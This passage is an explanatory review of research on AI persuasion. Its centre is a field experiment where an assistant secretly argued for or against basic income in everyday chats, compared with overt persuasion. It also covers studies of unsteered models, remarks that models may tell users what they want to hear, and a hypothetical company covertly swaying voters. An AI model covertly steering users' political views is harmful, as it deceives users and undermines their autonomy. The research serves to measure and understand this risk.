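The overt conversation also had an advantage in timing, because people in that group answered the questions immediately afterwards, while many in the stealth group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Among people who had a conversation suited to raising basic income within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.087 for a seven-day window. This comparison is only suggestive, because membership of these groups depended on what people chose to talk about. An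 earlier test on the same platform also found that effects faded. When the researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly argued in favour of social media, views moved by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced assistant. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 by the final survey.

Nobody knows how much of the overt effect would have lasted, because the researchers cancelled a planned second survey after seeing the small stealth effect. If a third of it had remained after a few weeks, as in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, it would have been 0.12 standard deviations, which is within the confidence interval for the effect on people reached by stealth. Part of the fivefold difference could therefore come from measuring the overt effect right away and the stealth effect after it had faded.

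Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla also tested whether more stealth conversations persuaded people more. They replayed each person's conversations from before the treatment to predict how often the assistant would have an opening to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views changed no more. This is good evidence that a stealth conversation has a much smaller effect than an overt one, but much weaker evidence that extra conversations add nothing. If each conversation had the same effect, the overall result would amount to only 0.028 standard deviations per conversation, so the two groups should differ by about 0.03, too little for this test to detect.

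### Supporters heard one side and opponents the other

The assistant always argued against the user's earlier view, so the experiment tested only two of the four possible combinations of user and assistant stance. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| | Argument for basic income | Argument against basic income |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier supporters** | Not tested | Stealth 0.022, overt 0.42 |
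| **Earlier opponents** | Stealth 0.057, overt 0.22 | Not tested |

In the overt conversations, supporters moved almost twice as far as opponents, a difference of about 0.20. The group sizes suggest a standard error of about 0.06 for that difference, so it is unlikely to be chance. It could mean that supporters of basic income are easier to persuade, that the case against it is stronger, or both. The experiment measures only the combined effect. Estimating the two separately would require also presenting supporters with the case for basic income and opponents with the case against it.

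The order reverses in the stealth group, though by a similar calculation that difference is smaller than its standard error. One possible reason is that the two sides weren't equally easy to work into a conversation. The instructions were identical except for the side, but people assigned arguments for basic income averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those assigned arguments against. The assistant also tended to acknowledge the policy's benefits before criticising it, but often argued for it without mentioning any drawbacks. Supporters may therefore have moved less because they received fewer and weaker arguments.

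The researchers randomly assigned a side to people who started out neutral, but the stealth group had only 99 of them, far too few to separate effects this small. The experiment also included no one who already agreed with the side being argued, so it can't show what would happen if a company promoted one side to all its users, some of whom would already agree and might become firmer in their view.

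### Models with no instruction to persuade

Most chatbots have no instruction to argue for a political position, but they may still influence people. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested this with models that gave comparatively liberal or conservative answers on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. The 2026 version reports results from 1,523 Americans. Each person chose "Support" or "Oppose" for one policy proposal on each topic, in most cases after a three-minute chat with a model. Some models had instructions to argue a side, while others had instructions only to stay on topic.

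Steering a model to argue for a side increased movement toward that side by 10.6 percentage points compared with unsteered conversations. The unsteered models had no detectable effect (−0.2 points). The odds of taking the conservative side were 0.98 times as high after talking with an unsteered conservative-leaning model as with an unsteered liberal-leaning one (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.17). The interval excludes the smallest ratio that Aldahoul and colleagues had decided in advance would matter, about 1.56.

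Another study did find that unsteered models influenced people. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared conversations with models to deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers questions about policy, studies balanced materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts and then answers the policy questions again. The study took 65 proposals from four such polls and had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six popular models, either about a group of related proposals or, as a control, about travel.

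For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after the conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two changes were positively associated for proposals on American politics (*p* = 0.02) and on how chatbots should behave (*p* = 0.01). They were not significantly associated after the travel conversations.

| | Aldahoul and colleagues | Hewitt and colleagues |
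|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 8, on four political topics | 65, on twelve topics, six of them about chatbots |
| Models | Chosen for their political leanings | Six popular models |
| Conversation | 3 minutes | About 10 minutes on average |
| First answer | None | 0–10 rating |
| Final answer | Support or oppose | 0–10 rating |
| Influence measured | Movement toward the model's leaning | Similarity to the changes in deliberative polls |

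These results are compatible. Suppose every model, whatever its leaning, moves people in a conservative direction on one proposal and equally far in a liberal direction on another. Comparing conservative-leaning with liberal-leaning models would then show no difference, and the two shifts would cancel out when averaged over proposals. Hewitt and colleagues' method would detect both shifts. They also found that the six models moved people in very similar ways, which fits this explanation.

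The unsteered models that Aldahoul and colleagues compared may not have differed much either. Across the models and issues they measured, about half the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. A model could therefore count as conservative-leaning just by being less liberal than the others. A choice between "Support" and "Oppose" also misses smaller changes, such as from 6 to 7 out of 10.

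The evidence that unsteered models resemble deliberation also warrants some caution. The lack of a significant association after the travel conversations may reflect noise, since the control group was only a third as large. A positive association also shows the direction of the changes but little about their size. Hewitt and colleagues report that individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot ones, but these are averages of absolute changes, so noise inflates them.

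One difference was that the spread of opinions narrowed after deliberation in the original polls but widened slightly after conversations with models. The widening was not significantly greater than in the control group (*p* = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

Aldahoul and colleagues never asked for people's earlier views on the proposals, so they couldn't compare people who already agreed with the model's argument with people who disagreed. They used political party instead, and found that people changed their views less when the model argued against their own party's side. This was the opposite of what they had predicted and what their pilot had suggested, and they say it needs replication.

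The researchers chose the topic in both studies, so neither shows how often people would have had these conversations on their own. Aldahoul and colleagues' participants sent no messages in 391 of the conversations, even with a chat window open and a timer running.

### The case that survey experiments overstate everyday risk

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also considers persuading people easy compared with getting their attention. Tadepalli adds that the strong persuasion found in studies has not appeared outside them. Tadepalli's argument is fairly weak, because an effect like the one in the field experiment would be almost impossible to notice without a large randomised trial.

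This reading holds only if political conversations with chatbots are rare and stay rare. At the end of September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' own platform, the midterms came up in 0.7% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

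Even when a small share of conversations are about elections, a larger share of people can have one. The stealth group averaged 65 conversations each over the eight weeks. If each conversation had an independent 0.51% chance of being about elections, about 28% of people would have at least one. The true share would probably be lower, since people interested in politics are likely to raise the subject repeatedly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla point out that these people's views also tend to be the hardest to change.

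This interpretation is also right only if brief mentions still have little effect when they continue for years, which an eight-week experiment can't show. Aldahoul and colleagues raise the possibility that small effects build up because people keep returning to the same assistant.

Companies might avoid giving chatbots hidden instructions to persuade if doing so drove users away or was likely to be discovered. People in the stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations each. But they sent about as many messages as everyone else, so their behaviour did not yet show any commercial cost. Outsiders could also discover a hidden instruction by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers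 become more political.

### The case that the field test understates a determined operator

The stealth assistant was deliberately restrained, and another model deleted its closing paragraphs when the mention of basic income seemed forced. A company could allow longer arguments, feed the assistant biased sources or train it to persuade. The assistant might also be more persuasive to people who had used it for years. Participants had used the platform for only four weeks before the experiment, and the consent form had told them they might encounter persuasive information.

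Other features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual, including the payments, the suggested economic questions and the choice of an issue on which few people have firm views. A determined operator could therefore do much better only if it could argue more forcefully without driving users away.

An operator could also start the conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of campaigns in the 2026 midterms used AI to text voters. These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, mostly to learn what voters care about but sometimes to change their minds. A campaign that contacts someone once has less to lose by seeming biased than a company that needs its users to come back.

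In the field experiment, overt conversations shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations on average, and eight weeks of stealth shifted them by about 0.03. An operator could therefore match the average effect of stealth by holding overt conversations with about 9% of a population (0.09 × 0.36 is about 0.03). Conversations with half the population would produce an average shift of 0.18 standard deviations. Both estimates assume that people who answer a campaign's texts respond like people who have agreed to take part in a study.

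For this reading to hold, enough people would have to reply and keep talking. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some in the political texting industry expect AI to be revolutionary, while others consider texts a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve. Reaching people also costs money. Simon reports that Chen, Kalla and colleagues put the cost per persuaded voter at $48 to $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The chatbot is cheaper, but by much less than the low price of generating text would suggest.

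The effect would also have to last until people vote. A campaign could get around this by holding its conversations in the final days, but its opponents could do the same. If both sides reached the same voters, their effects might largely cancel out. A chatbot company that secretly tried to sway voters might face no competition. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla accept that even an effect as small as the one they measured could matter in a close election.
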